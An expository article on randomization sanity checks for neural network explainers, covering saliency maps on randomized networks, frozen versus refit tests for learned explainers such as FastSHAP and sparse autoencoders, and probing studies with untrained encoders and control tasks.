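# Randomization sanity checks for learned explainers of neural networks

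## What a learned explainer is and what a randomization check asks

A randomization sanity check is a test for methods that explain neural networks. The tester runs an explanation method on a trained network and on a counterpart that lacks what the first one learned, then compares the results. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the two basic versions of the check for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They found that some widely used methods produced almost the same picture for a random network as for a trained one. Many explanation methods are now neural networks that must themselves be trained. For these, the original check splits into several tests for different questions, and it is easy to mistake one test's result for another's.

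### Networks and their explainers

A neural network computes a function from an input, such as the pixels of an image, to an output, such as a score for each possible class. The function depends on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training begins from random initialization, in which a program sets the weights to random numbers. A training procedure then changes the weights gradually so that the outputs better match the training labels, the correct answers that come with the training inputs. For a language model, the label is the next piece of text. Whatever the network learns from its data ends up in the weights. The designers choose the architecture, which is the number and kind of layers and the way they connect, and training does not change it. Between input and output, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called its activation, and much recent work tries to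 explain these vectors rather than the final output.

The studied model is the network that somebody wants to explain. The explainer is the procedure or module that produces the explanation.

Some explainers are formulas. The gradient, the standard example, gives for each input number the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly. It is computed from the model's weights by calculus, with no training. Other explainers are learned. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to estimate Shapley values quickly. A feature's Shapley value is its share of a prediction, found by averaging what the feature adds to every possible subset of the others. The number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, so exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. The second network takes the input and the class and estimates all the Shapley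 values in a single pass. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP, an established sampling method, needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to reach the same accuracy. Researchers call methods like FastSHAP amortized because one round of training serves every later explanation. FastSHAP's network never receives the weights or activations of the studied model, which affects it only through the loss that the network is trained to reduce.

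FastSHAP is an attribution predictor, one of several kinds of learned explainer. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the studied model's activations. Automated neuron descriptions come from a language model that receives the inputs on which a neuron is most active and describes what they have in common. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, called a latent, corresponds to a concept. An activation decoder is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a recent variant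 called the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model turns an activation into an English description and a second must reconstruct the activation from that description.

### Weight randomization and label randomization

In weight randomization the tester replaces some or all of the studied model's learned weights with random values and leaves the architecture and the inputs alone. In label randomization the tester shuffles the training labels and trains a fresh network of the same architecture on the same inputs. Such a network does learn something. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which takes memorization, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. What they could not learn is how images relate to their right labels, since the shuffled data no longer held that relation. Either procedure yields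 a null model, a stand-in for the studied model without the learned structure of interest. (Researchers have since built several more kinds.)

If an explanation stays the same when the learned content is removed, it was not about that content. Suppose one network is trained on CT scans with their real diagnoses and another on the same scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation of a scan looks the same for both networks, then, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, it does not depend on the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis. The argument is not limited to images. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) applies it to explanations that rank training examples by their relevance to a decision, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, extends it to any type of explanation that has a suitable similarity measure.

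A model with two weights illustrates the check. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that training produced the weights (3, 1) and a random draw gives (−0.5, 2). The gradient of f is the pair of weights, so the explanation and the learned content are the same two numbers. Replacing the trained weights with the random ones therefore changes the explanation from (3, 1) to (−0.5, 2), and the gradient passes the check.

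### Reading a failure and reading a pass

Failing a randomization check counts against using an explanation method for particular tasks. Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output. Adebayo and colleagues reject a method only when an invariance conflicts with the task. They compare explanation methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector uses no trained model, so it fails both checks completely, although its pictures look much like those of some explanation methods. It is unsuitable for debugging a network but still works well for finding edges. Similarly, an explanation that ignores the weights may reflect the architecture, which processes its input in non-trivial ways even before training. Such an explanation may be useful to someone studying the architecture, but it is unsuitable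 for finding out what the network learned, which is what most people want to know.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence. An explainer that reports the two weights in the wrong order would give (1, 3) for the trained model and (2, −0.5) for the random one. Its output changes as much as the gradient does, so it passes even though both explanations are wrong. An explainer that returned fresh random numbers at every call would pass too. This is a concern in practice, since *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that random factors in an explanation can raise its score on the check. The same paper warns against reading too much into a partial failure. Randomizing only the top layers leaves some statistics of the activations nearly intact, so an explanation with little noise should still resemble the original to some degree.

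The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the randomization check a "bare minimum requirement". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends routine comparison with a randomized network, but considers this a low bar because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Showing that a random network would have yielded a different explanation does not tell you which of them to believe.

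### Frozen tests and refit tests

A tester can run weight randomization in only one way when the explanation is the gradient. A learned explainer has its own weights, so the tester has to decide what to do with them.

For the input (2, 4), the trained two-weight model outputs 3·2 + 1·4 = 10. If an absent feature counts as zero, the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is its weight times its value, so the correct attribution is (6, 4). A FastSHAP-type explainer, trained well enough, has learned the function (3x₁, x₂) and returns exactly that. With the random weights, the output falls to 7 and the correct attribution becomes (−1, 8). But the explainer receives only the input, which hasn't changed, so it still returns (6, 4) and will do so whatever the model's weights are until someone retrains it.

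| Explanation of the input (2, 4) | Trained model (3, 1) | Random model (−0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Correct Shapley values | (6, 4) | (−1, 8) |
| Learned explainer, left as it was | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Learned explainer, retrained on the random model | – | (−1, 8) |

In a frozen test, the tester takes the explainer trained on the original model and applies it unchanged to the null model. In a refit test, the tester trains a new explainer on the null model using the same recipe. An explainer that receives only the input fails the frozen test by construction, however accurate it is. This failure shows that its explanations describe the model as it was when the explainer was trained. Such an explainer can still be used to explain the decisions of one fixed model, but not to find out whether later training has altered the model. The refit test checks whether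 explanations produced by the recipe reflect anything about the studied model.

Even FastSHAP can consult the studied model at the moment of use, through an optional correction that Jethani and colleagues offer. The correction takes the difference between the model's prediction and the sum of the attributions and spreads it evenly across the features. In the example, the frozen attributions add up to 10 and the random model's output is 7, so each attribution loses 1.5 and the explanation becomes (4.5, 2.5). A test that looked only for change would record some sensitivity to the weights, but the explanation still ranks x₁ above x₂, while the correct order for the random model is the reverse.

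Explainers that read activations fall somewhere between the extremes. Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, built one for a detector that flags suspicious connections in a changing network, such as fraudulent transfers. Their explainer uses the detector's internal representations. When they re-initialized the detector and kept the explainer, the attributions from before and after still had a correlation of 0.272. They attribute this to the explainer's trained weights, which still produce a structured ranking whatever the input. A method that optimizes every explanation from scratch against the randomized detector has no such weights, and they say its correlation collapses. They conclude that the check "carries a different meaning across explainer families". They give a figure only for the trained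 explainer, so they support the contrast by reasoning rather than measurement. The reasoning is sound, because they ran a frozen test on their explainer, whereas a method that starts from scratch only allows something like a refit test.

Refitting a learned explainer changes it even when the studied model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if two separate measures of direction matched it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for a larger dictionary, of 131,000 latents, on the bigger model Llama 3 8B. So if a tester refits a dictionary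 on a random network and finds that most of the latents are new, the result tells them little until they know how many would have been new with a change of seed alone. The problem may be milder than the percentages suggest, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction, while the others individually contribute little.

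### Comparing explanations and comparing scores

All the comparisons so far are output comparisons, which set one explanation beside another. Studies of learned explainers often make a score comparison instead. They score the quality of the explanations on the trained model and on the null model, then check whether the scores differ. Scores are easier to compare because each is a single number, whereas a dictionary's entries come in no particular order and two English descriptions can mean the same thing in different words. For a probe, the score is usually accuracy. For a sparse autoencoder, it may be explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. For a written description, it may be an auto-interpretability score, which measures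 how well the description predicts where a neuron or latent is active.

Two explainers can score equally well and still give different explanations. In the two-weight example, the original explainer has zero error on the trained model and the retrained explainer has zero error on the random one, but their explanations, (6, 4) and (−1, 8), have nothing in common. The same can happen with dictionaries. Suppose activations have two components, one dictionary consists of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another consists of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The activation (2, 1) has coefficients 2 and 1 in the first dictionary, and 2 and −1 in the second. Both dictionaries can rebuild every possible activation without error, so both have an explained variance of 1, but they share no entries. Real sparse autoencoders must also keep the number of active entries low, which narrows the choice of dictionary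 but doesn't determine it. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, shared latents got better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent, for definite articles and similar words in legal documents, scored 0.91 out of 1 although its match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.27.

The distinction matters most when the null model is random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a refit test on sparse autoencoders and found that in many settings the scores for random language models came close to those for trained ones. The dictionaries still differed. Latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular pieces of text, and they did not grow more complex in later layers as those from trained models did. Heap and colleagues also grant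 that a random network performs a basic sort of computation, which a sparse autoencoder might describe faithfully. Their result is evidence against inferring from a high score that the model learned the feature in training.

A false explanation can also score high when no null model is involved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that when descriptions are scored by reconstruction, a sentence may contain enough information to identify the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does.

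## Saliency maps on randomized networks, 2018

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's decision. Interest in these maps grew as convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over an image, began to win image-recognition contests before anyone could explain how they worked. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) warned that without this understanding people could improve models only by trial and error, and they proposed using visualization to gain it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had the narrower aim of ranking the pixels of one image by their influence on the score of one class.

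Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest. They fed the most and least salient pixels to a colour-based segmentation program and drew a box around the object it found. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%. The winner, which was not limited to class labels in training, had 29.9%, but their own fully supervised entry from the year before had 50.0% on the same dataset. The maps therefore carried information about where objects are, but this doesn't show which pixels the network relied on, and the segmentation program contributed to the result. By 2018 there were many competing methods, and researchers often judged them by how convincing the pictures looked.

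### The maps and their formulas

Let S(x) be the score that a network gives to some class for the image x. The oldest map is the gradient, E(x) = ∂S/∂x. Simonyan and colleagues justified it by analogy with a linear model. If the score were w·x + b, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. Near a given image, a linear function approximates a deep network's score, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For display, they took absolute values and, in colour images, the largest value across the three channels at each pixel. The resulting maps are noisy, which led researchers to look for cleaner ones.

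Gradient times input is x ⊙ ∂S/∂x, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For the two-weight model in the previous section, the input (2, 4) and the gradient (3, 1) give (6, 4).

Integrated gradients replace the single gradient with an average. The method takes a baseline x̄, usually an image of zeros, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

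The attributions then add up to S(x) − S(x̄), the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. In the two-weight model with a baseline of zero, the attributions are again (6, 4), because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere along the line.

Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation itself. A program normally computes a gradient by sending a signal from the output back through the layers. Many convolutional networks contain ReLUs, units that output max(0, z) for an incoming value z. When a backward signal r reaches a ReLU, the standard calculation passes r back if z > 0 and otherwise passes back 0. Guided backpropagation also requires r > 0, so it discards negative signals at every ReLU. The result is no longer the gradient of the score, but it shows crisper outlines than the gradient, which looks speckled.

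GradCAM uses the activations of the last convolutional layer, which form a stack of coarse images Aᵏ, one for each filter. Each image gets a weight αₖ, the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all its positions, and the map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The result is a blurry patch over a region of the picture. Guided GradCAM multiplies this patch by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

### Randomizing layers and shuffling labels

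Adebayo and colleagues applied these methods and a few related ones to three kinds of network. The largest was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, whose top five guesses include the right class for 93.9% of test images. The others were a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST. These two classified 99.2% and 98.7% of new digits correctly, respectively.

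Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, the tester replaces the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values, then works downward until no trained weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. After each step, the tester computes the map for the same image and compares it with the map from the original trained network. In independent randomization, the tester randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others. The cascade shows how much of the network one can randomize before the explanation changes, while the independent version shows whether the explanation depends on a particular layer. The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

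For label randomization, they used only the small networks. They trained copies on correct labels and on shuffled labels, then compared the copies' saliency maps for the same test image.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the change with several similarity measures, which later studies dispute. One was Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of pixels by importance, computed once with signed attributions and once with absolute values. For ImageNet, the paper added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness, and a correlation between histograms of edge directions. As a baseline for low scores, it compared maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and every average was within 0.005 of zero.

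### Which methods passed

The gradient and GradCAM passed. Their maps changed once the upper layers had lost their learned weights.

Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed both the weight test and the label test. Their maps hardly changed in the cascade or when any single layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues also tested an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of the same architecture with entirely random weights.

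A software error accounts for part of this result. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) got different maps when they ran guided backpropagation, and they confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were randomized. The central finding still held in their own run on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, where the guided map stayed the same when they randomized the last layer, which decides between classes. The claim that the map stays the same even when randomization reaches the early layers is less secure, and so is the X-ray comparison, because the early layers were random there too.

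Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave different results depending on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. In the cascade, the object in the picture remained recognizable long after the upper layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed well above zero. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Someone looking at an ordinary heat map, which shows only magnitudes, would have concluded that the explanation had changed little, although the network had lost what it had learned about telling classes apart.

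Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the tasks used in these experiments confound the results, so flaws in the methods do not explain all of the failures.

### Why a map can survive random weights

Gradient times input maps from trained and randomized networks can look similar in absolute value but not when signs are kept, because the gradient depends on the weights and the input does not. Take four pixels with values (5, 0, 0, 4) and two unrelated random gradients, (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.6) and (−0.9, 0.4, −0.2, 0.5). The products are (1.5, 0, 0, −2.4) and (−4.5, 0, 0, 2). In absolute value, both maps highlight the first and last pixels, where the image is bright, but their signs are opposite. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied real images by random vectors and found that the input's structure was still visible in the product.

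Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the explanation by computing integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the input multiplier (x − x̄). Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade onward, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the maps that included it. On MNIST with shuffled labels, only the version with the multiplier showed the shape of the digit. The averaged gradient in the method therefore responds to training, but the multiplier hides this visually. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at both versions.

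Guided backpropagation does not multiply the gradient by the input, so its failure needs another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues started from its resemblance to an edge detector and analyzed a very small network, which passes a single 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then a sum of some of the filter's nine weights, and which weights are included depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are active. The gradient is constant in a uniform region because the same pattern of ReLUs is active throughout. That pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map.

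A single row of pixels shows how an untrained network can produce a saliency map that outlines an edge. Suppose the pixel values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and the untrained filter is (2, 1, −2). Where the pixels under the filter are equal, its response is positive because its weights sum to 1. At the two positions where the filter spans the step, the responses are 2 + 1 − 10 = −7 and 2 + 5 − 10 = −3, so those ReLUs are off. The gradient of the summed ReLU outputs is −1, −2, 2 and 3 at the four pixels around the step, and 1 at every other pixel away from the ends of the row. The outline therefore comes from the image and the convolution, not from learning.

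In this example, the network's output adds up the ReLUs with weights of +1, so every backward signal is positive. Guided backpropagation therefore discards nothing and gives the same result as the gradient, and both behave like edge detectors. The example can't explain why the gradient passes the check in deep networks but guided backpropagation doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues could only suggest that something similar might hold for stacked layers.

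Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found what separates the two methods. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer of N random filters, followed by ReLUs and a layer of random output weights. Consider one small patch y of the image. Each filter w that responds positively to the patch sends a copy of itself back into the map, multiplied by its output weight V. Guided backpropagation keeps only the copies with positive V. With many filters, the sum approaches N times the average term, which is

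E[max(V, 0)] · E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c²/2π) · y/‖y‖

where c is the standard deviation of the random weights and 1(w·y > 0) equals 1 for filters that respond positively and 0 for the rest. The right-hand side points in the direction of y, so the map reproduces the patch.

If the patch is (1, 0) and eight filters of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions, the three that respond positively are (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Their sideways components cancel, so their sum, (2.41, 0), points in the same direction as the patch. Any large set of random filters is close to evenly spread, so the same thing happens whatever the draw. If all patches have about the same norm, reassembling them gives approximately the original image, whichever class the user asks about. For the true gradient, the first factor in the formula is E[V] instead of E[max(V, 0)]. This average is zero because positive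 and negative output weights are equally common, so the copies of the image cancel and only noise remains.

The number of filters needed grows with filter size, which depends on the architecture. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand are needed for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, so each acts as a very large filter. Guided backpropagation gave a worse picture on such a network, even with 70,000 hidden units and a shrunken image, than on a convolutional network with 64 filters. Adebayo and colleagues describe the architecture as a prior, a built-in assumption about images, and cite work in which an untrained convolutional network, fitted to one picture, could remove noise or fill in missing parts.

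The proof covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer an approximate argument and experiments. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and doesn't appear in the map. Later convolutional layers filter out more, including much of the background. The resulting map is a partial copy of the image, nearly the same for every class. In VGG-16, random weights in the final, fully connected layers left the guided map almost unchanged, while random weights in the first convolutional layer blurred it. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed.

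These experiments also show where the comparison with an edge detector fails. On a trained network, guided backpropagation leaves out some of the background, which an ordinary edge detector would keep. On a fully random VGG-16, it reproduces the background too. Guided maps therefore depend on the learned weights of the early convolutional layers, and a correctly programmed cascade should change the maps when it reaches those layers. The maps can show which parts of an image the early layers respond to, but not why the network chose one class over another, which is what people mostly used them for.

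Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in a family of methods that use their own rules to pass a "relevance" score backward through the network. Several of these rules pass on only positive contributions, so each backward step multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeating such steps drives all score vectors toward one direction. For example, three multiplications by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turn the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (14, 13) and (13, 14), which have a cosine similarity of 0.997. By the time the scores reach the pixels, the starting class affects little except their overall scale, which normalization removes before display.

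In tests on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, almost all the methods with modified rules showed this convergence. Their maps were nearly identical when explaining a random class instead of the correct one. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, was one exception. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that they had identified the cause. They acknowledge that the defect may not matter for every purpose. For instance, signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan may be local and spread over the whole image, so a map of low-level features is enough.

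Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a single explanation for guided backpropagation and several of the relevance rules. These methods all discard terms that point away from a layer's activations, so the backward signal lines up with the activations at each layer and, at the bottom, with the image. This alignment survives random weights as long as they favour no direction, a milder condition than the normal distribution that Nie and colleagues assumed. But when Zheng and colleagues set most of the upper weights of VGG-16 to zero instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their content. A method whose maps barely change when the upper layers are randomized may therefore still be sensitive to other changes in those layers.

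### Text classifiers and object detectors

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the cascade on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated gradients changed after randomization with or without the multiplier, and their typical cosine similarity with the original explanation was close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons. First, a language model represents each word as a long vector of numbers, which has no outlines for the eye to recognize. Second, the method adds up the attributions over the whole vector to get one score per word, so positive and negative values tend to cancel.

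Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, which makes the two sets of results look more different than they are. The signed rank correlation for images also dropped to nearly zero once the last layer was randomized, with and without the multiplier. The methods responded to the weights in both cases, but with images, a visible structure survives in the picture and keeps SSIM high.

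In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients on three object detectors, networks that find several objects in a scene and draw a box around each. They ran each method with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. They scored the maps of the randomized detectors on six visual criteria, such as whether the map still picked out edges or changed in texture. All the methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation only 1.

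Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. The scores are based on visual judgement of 15 images, and the details fit the earlier theory better than the conclusion suggests. Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on this detector, and both pass. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized network produced a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM between the guided backpropagation maps before and after randomization even though the pattern had shifted across the image.

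## Probes on untrained encoders and random labels, 2018 to 2025

In 2018, the year of the saliency tests, language researchers were also comparing trained networks with random ones, but their explainers were probes, which have to be trained. To build a part-of-speech probe, a researcher runs the studied model on sentences whose words people have tagged as "noun", "verb" and so on, records the activation vector h at each word, and trains the probe to predict the tag from h while keeping the studied model's weights fixed. A linear probe computes one score per tag, Ah + b, and converts the scores to probabilities, so its only learned parameters are the matrix A and the vector b. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more layers of ReLUs before the scores.

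Even a linear probe, about the simplest kind of trained explainer, gives ambiguous results, because it learns from labels that the studied model may never have received. High accuracy at identifying verbs could mean that the activations encode which words are verbs, or only that they distinguish one word from another and the probe has learned which words tend to be verbs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk". A probe can learn to link this word's vector to the tag "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence. More generally, if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

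### Untrained encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, studied encoders that turn a sentence into one vector. They wrote ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. One encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence word by word in both directions while updating a running vector, then keeps the largest value each entry reached. They trained copies of it on several tasks, including translation, and left one copy with random weights. The table compares probe accuracy, in per cent, on five of the probing tasks.

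| Probing task | Always guessing the most common class | Average of the word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained on English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether someone replaced a word | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
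| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

Training the encoder barely improved the probe's results for tense. The untrained encoder was only partly random, because it still received word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text, and those vectors encode tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most frequent tense in the sentence, so a rough average of the word vectors was enough to identify it.

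Word vectors don't explain the result for replaced words, because averaging them did little better than chance. Conneau and colleagues attribute the untrained encoder's 73.3% to its architecture but could not say which part was responsible. In a preliminary comparison, the probe on this encoder classified 83% of the sentences as altered when only about half were, and they could find no pattern in its errors.

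The gain from training also depends on the architecture. Translation training raised accuracy on top-level phrases by 10 points for the encoder in the table, but by 30 points for a convolutional encoder, which started from 47.5%. After training, the two encoders were about four points apart. The difference between a trained network and its randomly initialized counterpart therefore measures what training added to one architecture, and a small difference may mean that the random network already scored well. Training can also make information harder to read, as the last row of the table shows.

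Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used a stricter null model, an LSTM whose word vectors were also random. They trained MLP probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags and, as a harder task, 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They trained each probe on all the labelled sentences, then on 10% and 1% of them. The next table gives accuracies for the first LSTM layer; those for the untrained network are the better of two random draws. The simple baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

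| Task and share of probe training data | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When probes were trained on all the data, the language model led the untrained network by only 2.9 points on parts of speech. With 1% of the data, it led by 20.3 points, and the untrained network fell below the simple baseline. Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that a probe with many examples can memorize combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which doesn't require a trained network. A probe given only the random word vectors matched the simple baseline at about 90%.

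They tested whether the tagging probes relied only on recognizing words by training other probes to name a neighbouring word from the activation. The untrained LSTMs beat every trained one at this task. If the tagging probes had relied only on word recognition, the untrained networks should have won at tagging too, but they lost, so the trained networks' activations must contain some information about syntax beyond word identity.

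The random networks also helped correct a claim about where networks store information. Earlier work on translation models had found parts of speech easier to predict from the first layer than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in untrained LSTMs, which suggests that the difference comes from stacking the layers rather than from training.

All these comparisons are refit tests that compare scores. A frozen test would be of little use because a probe learns the directions in which one network's activations encode the information, and another network may encode the same information in different directions.

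### Random labels for the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, left the studied model unchanged and randomized the labels the probe had to learn. They drew a random part-of-speech tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. For example, "walk" might become an adverb in every sentence, whether it was really a noun or a verb. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the control task has the same 45 possible answers as the real task, in about the same proportions. English grammar doesn't help with the control task, so the probe has to memorize a separate answer for each word.

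Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from bidirectional LSTMs. The linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP could have got most of its accuracy on real tags by memorizing words, so its 0.1-point advantage is no evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a non-linear form.

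Dropout, which limits a network by switching off random units during training, did not help. At a rate of 0.4, the MLP's selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, lowering accuracy on random tags to 80.6% while accuracy on real tags was still 97.2%. On the harder task of finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the small linear-type probes were less accurate than the best MLPs, even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned both for selectivity. They conclude that a simple probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, so the most selective probe is not always the best choice.

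Control tasks resemble label randomization, but they keep the trained network unchanged and train only the explainer, here a probe, on random labels. The result shows how much the probe can learn by itself from the network's activations. Hewitt and Liang also randomized the labels differently, giving each word a fixed random label. A probe that has memorized these labels can answer correctly in new sentences, so the test can measure how well it memorized. If the labels were shuffled separately for each example, nothing would carry over to new examples, and every probe would score at chance on a test set.

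The control task also affects how to interpret comparisons with untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's trained word vectors through an LSTM with random weights. A linear probe for parts of speech was about as accurate on this network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. The similar accuracies need not mean that the second layer learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from that layer, so a probe that does well there has less opportunity to rely on them. This agrees with Zhang and Bowman's finding that words are easiest to identify from untrained networks.

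A control task tests only for the shortcut it was designed to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. A second control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which shows whether the probe can tell successes from failures when position no longer helps. All 50 probes in the main results beat this second control.

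### Objections to limiting the probe

Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn a random labelling. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe prompts the language model itself for the answer, and other tests in the paper suggested that the probe learned little on its own. It still reached 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper argues that if the probe alone learned the control task, it should be able to do so from any representations. Control accuracy may therefore partly reflect the studied model, which has to distinguish words to process them. Low selectivity is still a warning that memorization could explain a result, but it doesn't prove that it does.

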